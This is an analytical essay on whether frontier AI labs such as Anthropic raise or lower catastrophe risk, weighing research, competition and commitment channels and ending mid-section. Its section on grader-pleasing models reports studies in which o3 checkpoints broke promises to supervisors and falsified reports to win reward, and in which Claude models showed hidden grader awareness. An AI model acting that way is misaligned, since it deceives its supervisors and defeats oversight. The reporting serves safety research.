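# Sign uncertainty and cluelessness in estimating an AI lab's net effect on risk

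## What an uncertain sign means for a lab's effect on risk

Sign uncertainty is doubt about the direction of an effect, not its size. It matters a good deal for companies that build advanced AI and say they do so partly to make an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, less likely. For example, informed people disagree about whether the chance of an AI catastrophe would be lower or higher if nobody had founded Anthropic, and some of them doubt their own answers. Philosophers call the extreme case cluelessness, where a person has no good basis for saying which of two acts has the better consequences.

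Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to give safety a higher priority. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and it ended its first day of public trading in November 2026 with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Anthropic describes its case for existing as "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document about how its models should behave. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for safety-focused labs to be among the makers of the most capable systems than to leave that work to developers who care less about safety.

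### Net effect and the comparison world

To ask whether the bet is a good one is to compare two probabilities. A lab's net effect on risk is

net effect = P(catastrophe, with the lab as it is) − P(catastrophe, in the comparison world)

where the comparison world is the alternative against which one judges the lab. A minus sign means that the lab lowers risk and a plus sign that it raises risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 10.0% with the lab and 10.3% without it, the net effect is −0.3 percentage points. Nobody can rerun history with and without Anthropic and count the catastrophes, so both figures are credences: degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities. Two people with the same evidence may hold different ones.

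The first term of the subtraction is the same for everyone who asks about the actual company, but the second depends on which comparison world they choose. People often leave that choice unstated, and at least three comparison worlds are in common use.

In the first, nobody founds Anthropic, but this leaves most of the alternative history unspecified. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, which would then have kept some of its most safety-minded staff and had one fewer rival. They might have gone to universities or into government, or another group might have raised the same money for a company with less interest in safety. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, notes that anyone who runs this thought experiment should try to imagine what all of the company's current staff would be doing instead. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* makes a related complaint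 about a larger comparison, AI development without the people who worried about AI early on. It argues that those who blame these people for speeding up the field tend to assume the field would have cared about safety anyway, so they remove the harm these people did from the comparison but not the good.

The second comparison is with a world in which Anthropic closes today. Everything it has done so far happened in both worlds, so it cancels out. If its founding set off a race that nobody can now call off, that harm counts against it only in the first comparison. The second depends on where its staff, customers and computing power would go next. A person can therefore consistently believe that founding Anthropic raised risk and that closing it would raise risk again.

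In the third scenario, the company continues to operate but stays behind the frontier and studies safety on less capable models. Singh (2026) recounts in *Anthropic* that the company's founders kept an early Claude from the public because they feared starting a race, and that OpenAI started one anyway. This is some evidence that holding back achieves less than one would hope, but it concerns only one release. It tells us little about what would happen if a lab held back for years and the rest of the field knew that it would.

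The sign of a lab's net effect can depend on which alternative the lab is compared with. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the chance of catastrophe is 10.0% with Anthropic as it is, 10.3% if nobody had founded it, 10.5% if it closes now, and 9.8% if it drops behind the frontier and stays there. Its net effect is then −0.3 percentage points compared with never having been founded, −0.5 compared with closing now, and +0.2 compared with dropping behind. A defender who says the company lowers risk and a critic who says it raises risk could both accept all four figures, because they could be comparing it with different alternatives.

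Anthropic's "calculated bet" assumes that without Anthropic, powerful AI would arrive anyway and less careful developers would be at the frontier. Compared with that world, a more careful lab looks good almost by definition. The argument depends on powerful AI coming "regardless". If one more well-funded competitor changes how soon powerful AI arrives, or how hurriedly other companies build it, then AI is not, in the relevant sense, coming regardless of what Anthropic does, and the comparison omits one of the disputed effects.

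### Channels, and three sources of doubt

People rarely estimate the two probabilities directly. They usually think about channels, the causal routes by which a lab changes risk, such as the research it publishes or the pressure it puts on rivals. The expected effect of a channel is the average of its possible effects, weighted by probability. If someone has a credence of 0.7 that a lab's research lowers risk by 0.8 points, and of 0.3 that it raises risk by 0.2 points, the expected effect is 0.7 × (−0.8) + 0.3 × (+0.2) = −0.5 points. This person thinks the research lowers risk in expectation but has a 30% credence that it raises risk. These two claims are easy to confuse in argument, but they are consistent.

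Doubt about the sign of the total can come from three places.

The sign of a lab's net effect can be uncertain even when people agree on the direction of every channel, because some channels raise risk, others lower it, and people are unsure of the sizes. They might all accept that a safety technique lowers risk when other labs adopt it and that an extra competitor at the frontier raises risk, but have no idea which effect is larger. Better measurement would help here.

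Informed people may disagree about whether a single channel raises or lowers risk. For example, a lab's public promise to test its models for dangerous abilities may lower risk by leading rivals to make the same promise. It may also raise risk by convincing legislators that the industry is handling the problem, so that they drop a law that would have done more. One can often split such a channel into two narrower ones that run in opposite directions, and the disagreement is then about their sizes. The split helps only if people can agree on what would have happened otherwise, in this case on whether the law had any chance of passing.

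*Unlisted effects.* A list of channels contains only the effects its author thought of. Philosophers call this condition unawareness, and it differs from the other two because taking more care over the listed items doesn't reduce it. In 2021, someone listing the consequences of founding a small research company might easily have left out the demands of public shareholders. The Associated Press reports that such shareholders now press the company for profits from a technology that its own leaders describe as an existential threat.

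### Why signs do not add up

It would be convenient if one could settle the total from directions alone, by noting which channels raise risk and which lower it. Computer scientists have worked out exactly how far that method goes. A qualitative probabilistic network, the subject of Michael Wellman's *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990), is a diagram of causes and effects in which each arrow carries a sign in place of a table of probabilities. For yes-or-no variables, A has a positive influence on B if

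Pr(B given A and x) ≥ Pr(B given not-A and x), for every x

where x stands for any state of the other circumstances that bear on B. A negative influence reverses the inequality. The words "for every x" make this a demanding definition. A promise that lowers risk when no law is in prospect and raises it when one is gets neither a plus nor a minus. It gets a question mark, for "undetermined".

*Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 2013) gives two rules for combining signs. One is that signs multiply along a chain of causes, so if the sign of every link is known, the sign of the whole chain is known too. Suppose that an additional frontier lab increases the pressure on rivals to release quickly (plus), that more pressure leaves less time for testing (minus), and that more testing makes a catastrophe less likely (minus). Plus times minus times minus is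 plus, so by this route the lab raises risk.

Parallel routes to the same outcome add, and here the trouble starts:

| Sum of two influences | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | ? | + | ? |
| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **0** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

If only the sign of each channel's effect on risk is known, the sign of the total is undetermined whenever one channel raises risk and another lowers it. It is also undetermined if the sign of even one channel is unknown, however many of the others are clear. Five channels that lower risk and one that raises it still leave the total undetermined, because the one may be larger than the five together. An argument that lists many ways in which a lab helps and concedes one way in which it harms has therefore not yet shown whether the lab raises or lowers risk overall.

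*Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Liu and Wellman, 2013) gives two reasons why a sign can be a question mark. The direction of the effect may vary with circumstances, or it may be definite but impossible to determine without the numbers that the sign notation omits. In the paper's example, a flu shot makes flu less likely and a sore arm more likely. Both flu and pain reduce a person's wellbeing, so the signs alone don't determine the shot's net effect. If taking the shot and being well are both yes-or-no variables, however, a complete set of probabilities does determine it. Similarly, Anthropic either exists or does not, and a catastrophe either happens or does not, so a person with an exact credence for everything relevant would find that Anthropic's net effect on the risk was negative, positive or zero. Whether anyone has such credences, or should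 have them, is a much harder question, and a large part of the literature on cluelessness is about it.

When two paths have opposite signs, a rough ranking of their strengths can be enough to determine the net sign, without exact numbers. Renooij and van der Gaag (2013), in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*, sort influences into strong and weak around a cut-off. In their example, antibiotics cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, but also disturb gut bacteria, which causes diarrhoea too. With a cut-off of 0.30, both links on the typhoid path are strong and both links on the gut path are weak. The typhoid path therefore lowers the chance of diarrhoea by at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and the gut path raises it by at most 0.09, so antibiotics cannot raise the chance overall. The method worked here because experts could say which links were strong, but Anthropic's defenders and critics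 disagree about which links are strong in its case.

Even when the sign of the overall effect is unknown, the signs of individual effects can rule out some options. Wellman considers a doctor deciding whether to run a somewhat risky test and whether to give a treatment with side effects. Of eight possible strategies, only three remain: do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat those who test positive. Testing and then ignoring the result, for example, is foolish whatever the numbers are. Similarly, if a lab's safety research lowers risk, a frontier lab that does this research is better than one that competes just as hard and does none. But this does not establish whether having that lab is better than having no lab at all.

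### An invented ledger

Calculating a lab's total effect on risk requires the size of each effect as well as its sign. The example below uses invented figures to illustrate what we can and cannot learn from the sizes, and later arguments build on it. The lab in the example affects catastrophe risk through three channels. Each effect is measured in percentage points, relative to a world in which nobody founded the lab.

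| Channel | Best guess | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Competition | +0.4 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Commitments | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| **Total** | **−0.3** | **−1.7** | **+1.7** |

"Research" covers the safety work the lab does and publishes. "Competition" covers the pressure it puts on rivals. Its lowest value is slightly negative to allow for what Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* calls a "race to the top", in which developers must compete to be the safest. "Commitments" covers the lab's public promises about testing and restraint and their influence on other companies and on law. All three ranges include zero, so each channel is contested in the sense given above.

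Each best guess is an expected effect, so the guesses can be added even if the channels depend on one another, and the expected net effect is −0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.3. If the column listed each channel's most likely value instead, the sum would generally have no clear meaning. The addition also assumes that the ledger counts no effect twice. For instance, if a published technique makes models both safer and more profitable, its commercial side must be entered under research or competition, but not both.

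The low end of the total assumes that every channel is at its lowest value at once, and the high end assumes that every channel is at its highest. The ledger doesn't show how likely either case is, because a range doesn't give the probability of its ends. If the three errors are independent, the extremes are very unlikely. But the errors may well share a cause. Someone who has misjudged how rivals respond to Anthropic will probably have misjudged both competition and commitments, possibly in the same direction.

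A tally of a lab's effects on risk omits any that nobody has thought of, which has the same result as counting them as zero.

The best guesses imply that this lab lowers risk, but the range for its net effect is more than eleven times the size of the best guess and extends equally far in both directions. A modest change to one input, to what is called its switching value, would be enough to reverse the sign. Two people can accept every range in the table, agree that the lab's research lowers risk, that competition raises it and that the commitments lower it a little, and still disagree about whether the world would be safer without the lab. For example, one person puts research at −0.7, competition at +0.2 and commitments at −0.3, for a net effect of −0.8, while the other puts them at −0.2, +0.7 and −0.1, for a net effect of +0.4.

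## Safety research that might raise risk

The invented ledger put a lab's research at −0.5 points, with a range that ran up to +0.2. It may seem odd that safety research could raise risk at all. The main reason is that work which makes an AI system safer often makes it more useful too, and a more useful system brings in money that pays for more powerful ones. A finding can also reach people who want to do harm with it. (Rivals may take more risk when safety improves, but that belongs with competition between labs.)

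Anthropic trains models on human feedback, studies their internal workings and uses them to look for security flaws. People have argued over whether each of these raises or lowers risk.

### Training on human feedback

A language model starts by learning to predict text. This makes it good at continuing a document but not at doing what someone asks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly.

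In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano defends the work he did on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, where his manager was Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic. He thinks the simplest plausible way to get AI to do what people want is to have humans evaluate its actions and train it towards the ones they rate well. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable model might behave well only until it can get away with something worse. But most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons, so the deeper difficulties didn't interest them. He argues that a working basic version would let people study those difficulties, and that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also need a model that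 can learn from expensive supervision.

Critics reply that RLHF made chatbots commercially viable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He said ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that it had brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also doubted that someone else would soon have done the same, because no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system. He didn't count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from the same team.

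Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought ordinary training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, provided a rough test a few weeks later. It behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable", and he took it as an example of what a company gets from the next best technique. Someone else in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. The case is weak evidence either way because it rests on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the system.

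Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing about the money. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was content with that estimate. They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up powerful AI. Christiano estimated that, overall, withholding it would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money was aimed more directly at general AI than most investment was, and that there was some chance ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. Christiano's "wild guess" was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

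Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that any negative effect "must be quantitatively compared against positive effects". That comparison depends on how much sooner the safety benefits arrived, and how much sooner the commercial ones did. If RLHF was bound to come soon, its early arrival did little commercial harm, but it also gave safety researchers only a short head start. Christiano concedes that much of the follow-up research didn't work well on the models of the time, and that he had misjudged the necessary model size by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could have waited and worked on something else in the meantime.

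### Safety gained against time lost

The comparison Christiano asks for fits in one line. Suppose a piece of research lowers the chance of catastrophe by *g* percentage points if it doesn't change when powerful AI arrives. Suppose it also brings powerful AI forward by *t* weeks, and each lost week adds *c* points, because there is less time for safety work and for governments to act. Then

net effect = (c × t) − g

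and the research lowers risk only if g/t, the safety gained per week lost, is greater than c.

Let g be 0.05 points and c be 0.01 points a week. Both numbers are invented, but the estimates of time lost come from the exchange between Christiano and Habryka. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so one row uses half of his estimate.

| Estimate of time lost | Weeks | Net effect (points) |
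|---|---|---|
| Christiano, his own work ("a few days") | about 0.5 | −0.045 |
| Christiano, release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Habryka, half the effect of ChatGPT | 4 to 8 | −0.01 to +0.03 |
| Habryka, the whole effect of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 | +0.03 to +0.11 |

On these numbers, the research's net effect changes sign if ChatGPT saved the industry more than five weeks, which is the switching value. Two people who agree on how much the research improved safety and on the value of a week would still disagree about the sign if one thinks ChatGPT saved the industry a month and the other thinks it saved three months.

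The value of a week is just as disputable. Christiano argues that slowing AI by making it less useful creates an overhang, in which people underestimate what AI can do for longer and progress is faster and more abrupt once they find out. He also expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous kind, so early weeks are worth less than late ones. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of delay. If they cancel four fifths of it, c falls to 0.002 and the switching value rises to 25 weeks. Even with Habryka's 16 weeks, the net effect would then be −0.018. If instead RLHF added only 0.01 points of safety and c stays at 0.01, one lost week cancels the benefit.

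OpenAI did this early work before Anthropic existed, so none of it counts toward Anthropic's net effect, at least when the comparison is with a world where Anthropic was never founded. It is still the most carefully argued example of a choice Anthropic faces whenever its research improves its products.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Critics also argued that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to do what looks good to whoever is judging, which is sometimes bad. Christiano replied that developers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes realistic examples of this problem much easier to produce and study.

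There is now good evidence that reinforcement learning can have this effect, though from a slightly different kind of training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Its scores came mainly from automatic checks, such as software tests, rather than from people. The researchers wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes the grader will reward. Both normally lead to the same behaviour, so observing the model doesn't show which it is doing.

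To separate the influence of developers' wishes from that of the grader's rewards, the researchers wrote thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts about what different parties want. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with those roles reversed. Both copies were then given a coding task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and they could finish the job only by breaking the promise. If a model acts only on what its developers want, its belief about the grader shouldn't affect its behavior.

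| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, and a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also favoured the grader more on harmless choices such as quotation marks, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please one party, and it mostly identified the right party.

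These were unfinished models that no customer ever used, and the promise-breaking scenario resembled those in the fake documents. The increase was also weaker on some of the coding tests than on others, so I would not read the 87% as a forecast of how a released product behaves. But the direction of the trend still matters for the calculation above. If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is grading it, some of the safety that RLHF seemed to provide may disappear when nobody can check. Then g is smaller than it looks, but the number of weeks lost is the same. The sign for this kind of research therefore depends on whether trained good behaviour persists without a grader, as well as on how much time was lost to the training. Højmark and colleagues could also only run their experiment because such models exist, which is roughly what Christiano said the early work was for.

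### Interpretability and the case for keeping it quiet

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity represents, and developers have begun to use their methods to check whether a model is tailoring its behaviour to the grader. Højmark and colleagues describe two cases from Anthropic in 2026. While training Claude Opus 4.8, the company used a monitor that reads internal activity. In about 5% of sampled episodes, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers showed that the model distinguished tasks that were easier to cheat on from harder ones. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

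Interpretability can lower risk by catching problems that a model's words don't reveal, but it can also raise risk because understanding why a system works helps developers build a better one. The results on Claude Fable 5 show how close these two uses are. A developer now knows where the model represents its grader, but also that suppressing this representation lowers reward, which is a reason not to suppress it.

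The dispute over interpretability research has mostly been about publication. The 2023 post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* asks whether findings might improve capabilities faster than they improve alignment. It concludes that there is no general answer and that each decision depends mainly on how easily the work advances alignment compared with capabilities. This is similar to the earlier ratio of safety gained to time lost, but nobody in this dispute has given estimates in weeks or dollars.

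In the discussion under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one commenter suggested that researchers who have decided not to work on capabilities needn't worry much about side effects, since these probably don't matter in expectation. Another replied that most interpretability research comes from people who have made no such decision, notably at Anthropic, which the commenter called the field's biggest publisher and which builds frontier models. I think the reply is right but incomplete. A frontier company's own engineers can use whatever its interpretability team finds, so keeping results private withholds them from rivals and outside safety researchers but not from the company's capabilities work.

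*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines an example of interpretability research contributing to capabilities work. The design of "Hungry Hungry Hippos", a language model architecture, drew on interpretability findings. The author thought the architecture was unlikely to bring powerful AI much closer, because its type probably wouldn't become standard. The example still persuaded the author to take publication risks more seriously and to favour less public ways of sharing results.

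*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field by crediting sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it processes a new one, with "numerous fundamental improvements" to models. It then urges researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. This will not reassure anyone who worries that interpretability speeds up AI. But the essay also notes that the useful analyses may have been informal and ad hoc, unlike the structured work for which the field is best known. The danger may therefore come less from the tools that safety teams publish than from engineers routinely working out why their model misbehaves and fixing it, which they would do even if there were no interpretability teams.

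The best-documented uses of this research from 2026 are for safety, such as the monitor for Claude Opus 4.8. This is weaker evidence of a net safety benefit than it seems, because a company has good reasons to announce that it caught a model thinking about its grader, and equally good reasons to say nothing when an internal analysis makes training cheaper. Whether a finding raises or lowers risk on balance depends on whether it is more useful for checking a model or for redesigning it, and much of the evidence on redesigning is private.

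### Finding security weaknesses

Computer security researchers have faced a similar publication problem for decades and have a convention for handling it. As Anthropic describes it, people who find a flaw disclose it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update before attackers learn of the flaw.

Whether a discovery helps defenders more than attackers depends on whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway and how quickly defenders can fix it. Suppose attackers would have found a flaw after 200 days, and a researcher finds it today. If the patch takes 60 days and everyone installs it promptly, the discovery prevents the attack. Now suppose attackers would never have found the flaw, the researcher publishes it after 90 days, and the patch takes a year. The discovery then gives attackers 275 days to exploit a flaw they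 would not otherwise have known about.

Anthropic's attack on HAWK in July 2026 is close to the ideal case for defenders. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message or website is genuine, and was designed to resist even quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. This took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The attack halves the scheme's effective key size. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it reduces the expected work needed to recover a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.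 The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's published code recovers a HAWK-256 key in under four hours on a 96-core server.

Nobody was using HAWK, so no user was exposed, and Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, a month before it published. Competitions like the one HAWK was in exist to find flaws before deployment. The same project also produced a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and a public benchmark for measuring how well language models break ciphers. The benchmark is a little harder to classify, because it helps people track a dangerous ability but also gives developers a score to improve. Anyone who reads the announcement also learns that $100,000 and a good enough model can now do this kind of work. Anthropic asks what researchers should do when a model breaks a system that people rely on, and leaves the question open.

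Ordinary software is further from the ideal, because people are already using it. In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could find flaws in their own code first (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

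If that forecast is right, attackers would soon have found many of these flaws anyway, and the restricted release gave defenders a head start. Like the "calculated bet", this argument assumes that the dangerous technology is coming regardless. It also assumes that defenders can use the time, but Anthropic concedes that checking, disclosing and patching flaws is now the bottleneck. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) noted that some of the flaws were dangerous and that "almost none of them has been patched". One of his readers objected that most of the flaws had been left unpatched because they were of no consequence. Both could be right, in which case the flaws that matter are the few that are dangerous, unpatched and easy for the next model to find.

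I think the restricted release probably lowered risk compared with a general release on the same day. Whether it lowered risk compared with never building the model is much less clear, because that depends on how far Anthropic's work brought forward the arrival of similar models elsewhere. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, but even such an attack would usually fall well short of extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

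### What benchmark correlations can measure

In all of these cases people are guessing how much a piece of research helps safety and how much it helps capabilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace some of this guesswork with data in *Safetywashing*. The title means presenting ordinary progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

They scored a few dozen language models on standard capability tests, such as mathematics problems and exam questions. They reduced each model's scores to a single number using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the models differ most. This number accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then ranked the same models on various safety benchmarks, adjusted so that a higher score always means safer, and calculated how closely each ranking matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of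 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists users' tricks to obtain harmful content | −31.4% |
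| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. The MT-Bench result bears on the RLHF dispute because doing what people prefer was hard to distinguish from being a better model. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on properties that don't improve automatically as models grow.

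Later work suggests that the correlations are not very stable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more knowledge were better at completing multi-step tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). With 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, although the samples were too small to establish a real change. An apparent early trade-off between two safety benchmarks also went from a correlation of −0.64 across seven models to +0.02 across 18. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that the scoring method affected safety scores more than the choice of test questions did. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that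 training aimed specifically at safety helped more than general progress would predict.

Better data would help with this, but even a perfectly stable correlation would not give the sign of a research project's effect on risk. A correlation describes how two scores vary across existing models, not how a particular piece of research would change either score or what would have happened without it, so it gives neither g nor t. The biosecurity correlation is −87.5% because more capable models know more that could help someone make a weapon, but research on removing that knowledge could well lower risk. The negative number means that the problem gets worse as models improve, which is a reason to do the research. Conversely, a technique that raises the QuALITY score may be ordinary capabilities work, but if it brings powerful AI forward by an hour, its effect on risk is close to zero.

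Safety research can affect the pace of AI even when the property it improves has a low correlation with capability. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it could not yet offer Mythos-level capabilities to everyone, because this required safeguards against misuse that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Resistance to misuse is the sort of property that Ren and colleagues found to be largely separate from capability. Research on safeguards can change who can use a model, and how soon its developer can start to earn money from it, without making the model more capable.

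## Frontier competition and voluntary commitments

When a new lab reaches the frontier, existing labs may copy its safety practices, because they compete with it for staff, customers and political goodwill. They may also hurry to keep up with it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mainly about the United States and China, describes how hurrying can leave developers less time to learn how to control AI, draw money and people away from safety, and make it harder to cooperate on safety research. It can also make developers more secretive, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. A lab may copy and hurry at once, for example by adopting a rival's test for dangerous abilities but giving its staff half as long to run it.

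### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders hope for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the most responsible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that this lets Anthropic lower the risk from the whole industry, not just from its own models. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract good staff, so rivals have to match those practices.

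Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is first-hand evidence that rivals notice, but not that they change what they do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care, but still thinks the effects are usually good.

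Amodei says a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz objects that if a lab can have much of the same good influence from second place, the case for leading is much weaker.

A lab's existence can lower risk even if its taking the lead raises it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab's good influence lowers risk by 0.3 points from second place and 0.4 from first, while the acceleration it causes raises risk by 0.1 points from second place and 0.3 from first. Compared with no lab at all, the lab then lowers risk by 0.2 points if it stays second but by only 0.1 if it leads, so taking the lead raises risk by 0.1 points.

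### Whether rivals would slow down

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, disagrees with the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a race, every company would prefer that they all slowed down, but each does better by racing whatever the others do, so anyone who joins is part of the problem. In July 2025 Karnofsky told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that too many people in AI don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He said Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, since they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily.

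He also considered a stronger case, in which everyone who shares his worries stays away from AI companies. He expected progress to slow only slightly, because others would get the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown in itself but thought the world would be worse off on balance, since a competitive company can develop cheap safety measures that others adopt and can show the public what powerful models do. Wiblin discloses in his introduction that Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic and that Karnofsky has a big financial stake in its success.

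Even if Karnofsky is right about what rivals want, they may still respond to competitive pressure. A company determined to win may test a model for eight weeks instead of four if nobody else is about to release a better one. When Wiblin asked about this, Karnofsky replied that most of any slowdown would come from the loss of people working on capabilities. His answer is a judgement about companies whose internal schedules outsiders can't see, and it concerns Anthropic leaving the race in 2025. When Anthropic began in 2021, fewer competitors were probably ready to take its place.

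Karnofsky's premise looks weaker after the events of 2026. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed an open letter, quoted by Reece (2026), stating that society may need "the option to buy time". Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably when Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Praising a proposal commits a company to very little, but people who didn't mind the risks would have had less reason to do it.

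### When a lead becomes a safety need

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team there, and left in the summer of 2026, partly from doubt that the company's existence made the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains how sincere concern about safety can make a race worse. People who believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Compromises on safety then become easier to justify, because falling behind looks like a danger to the world. Zarkesh recalls that the company first doubted whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to favour progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

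Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race considerably. It pushed the frontier, Chinese developers learned from its models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and OpenAI and Google came under pressure to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh also blames the company's hawkish attitude to China and its competitors for hampering cooperation. The two complaints share a cause. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. Thinking well of its competitors would make that speed harder to defend, so it has an incentive to think badly of them.

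The letter is good evidence of how people inside the company reasoned, because Zarkesh was there. It is weaker evidence of how much faster the race became, since it contains no estimate and no analysis of what OpenAI and Google would have done otherwise. An incentive to distrust rivals also doesn't show that those rivals deserve trust. Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent decision to delay a large training run, and believes it is now in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better. Zarkesh's doubts about Anthropic's record are therefore not an argument for closing the company now.

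### Teams that can skimp on safety

Two formal models show when an extra competitor or a safer technology raises risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the simpler one, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI.

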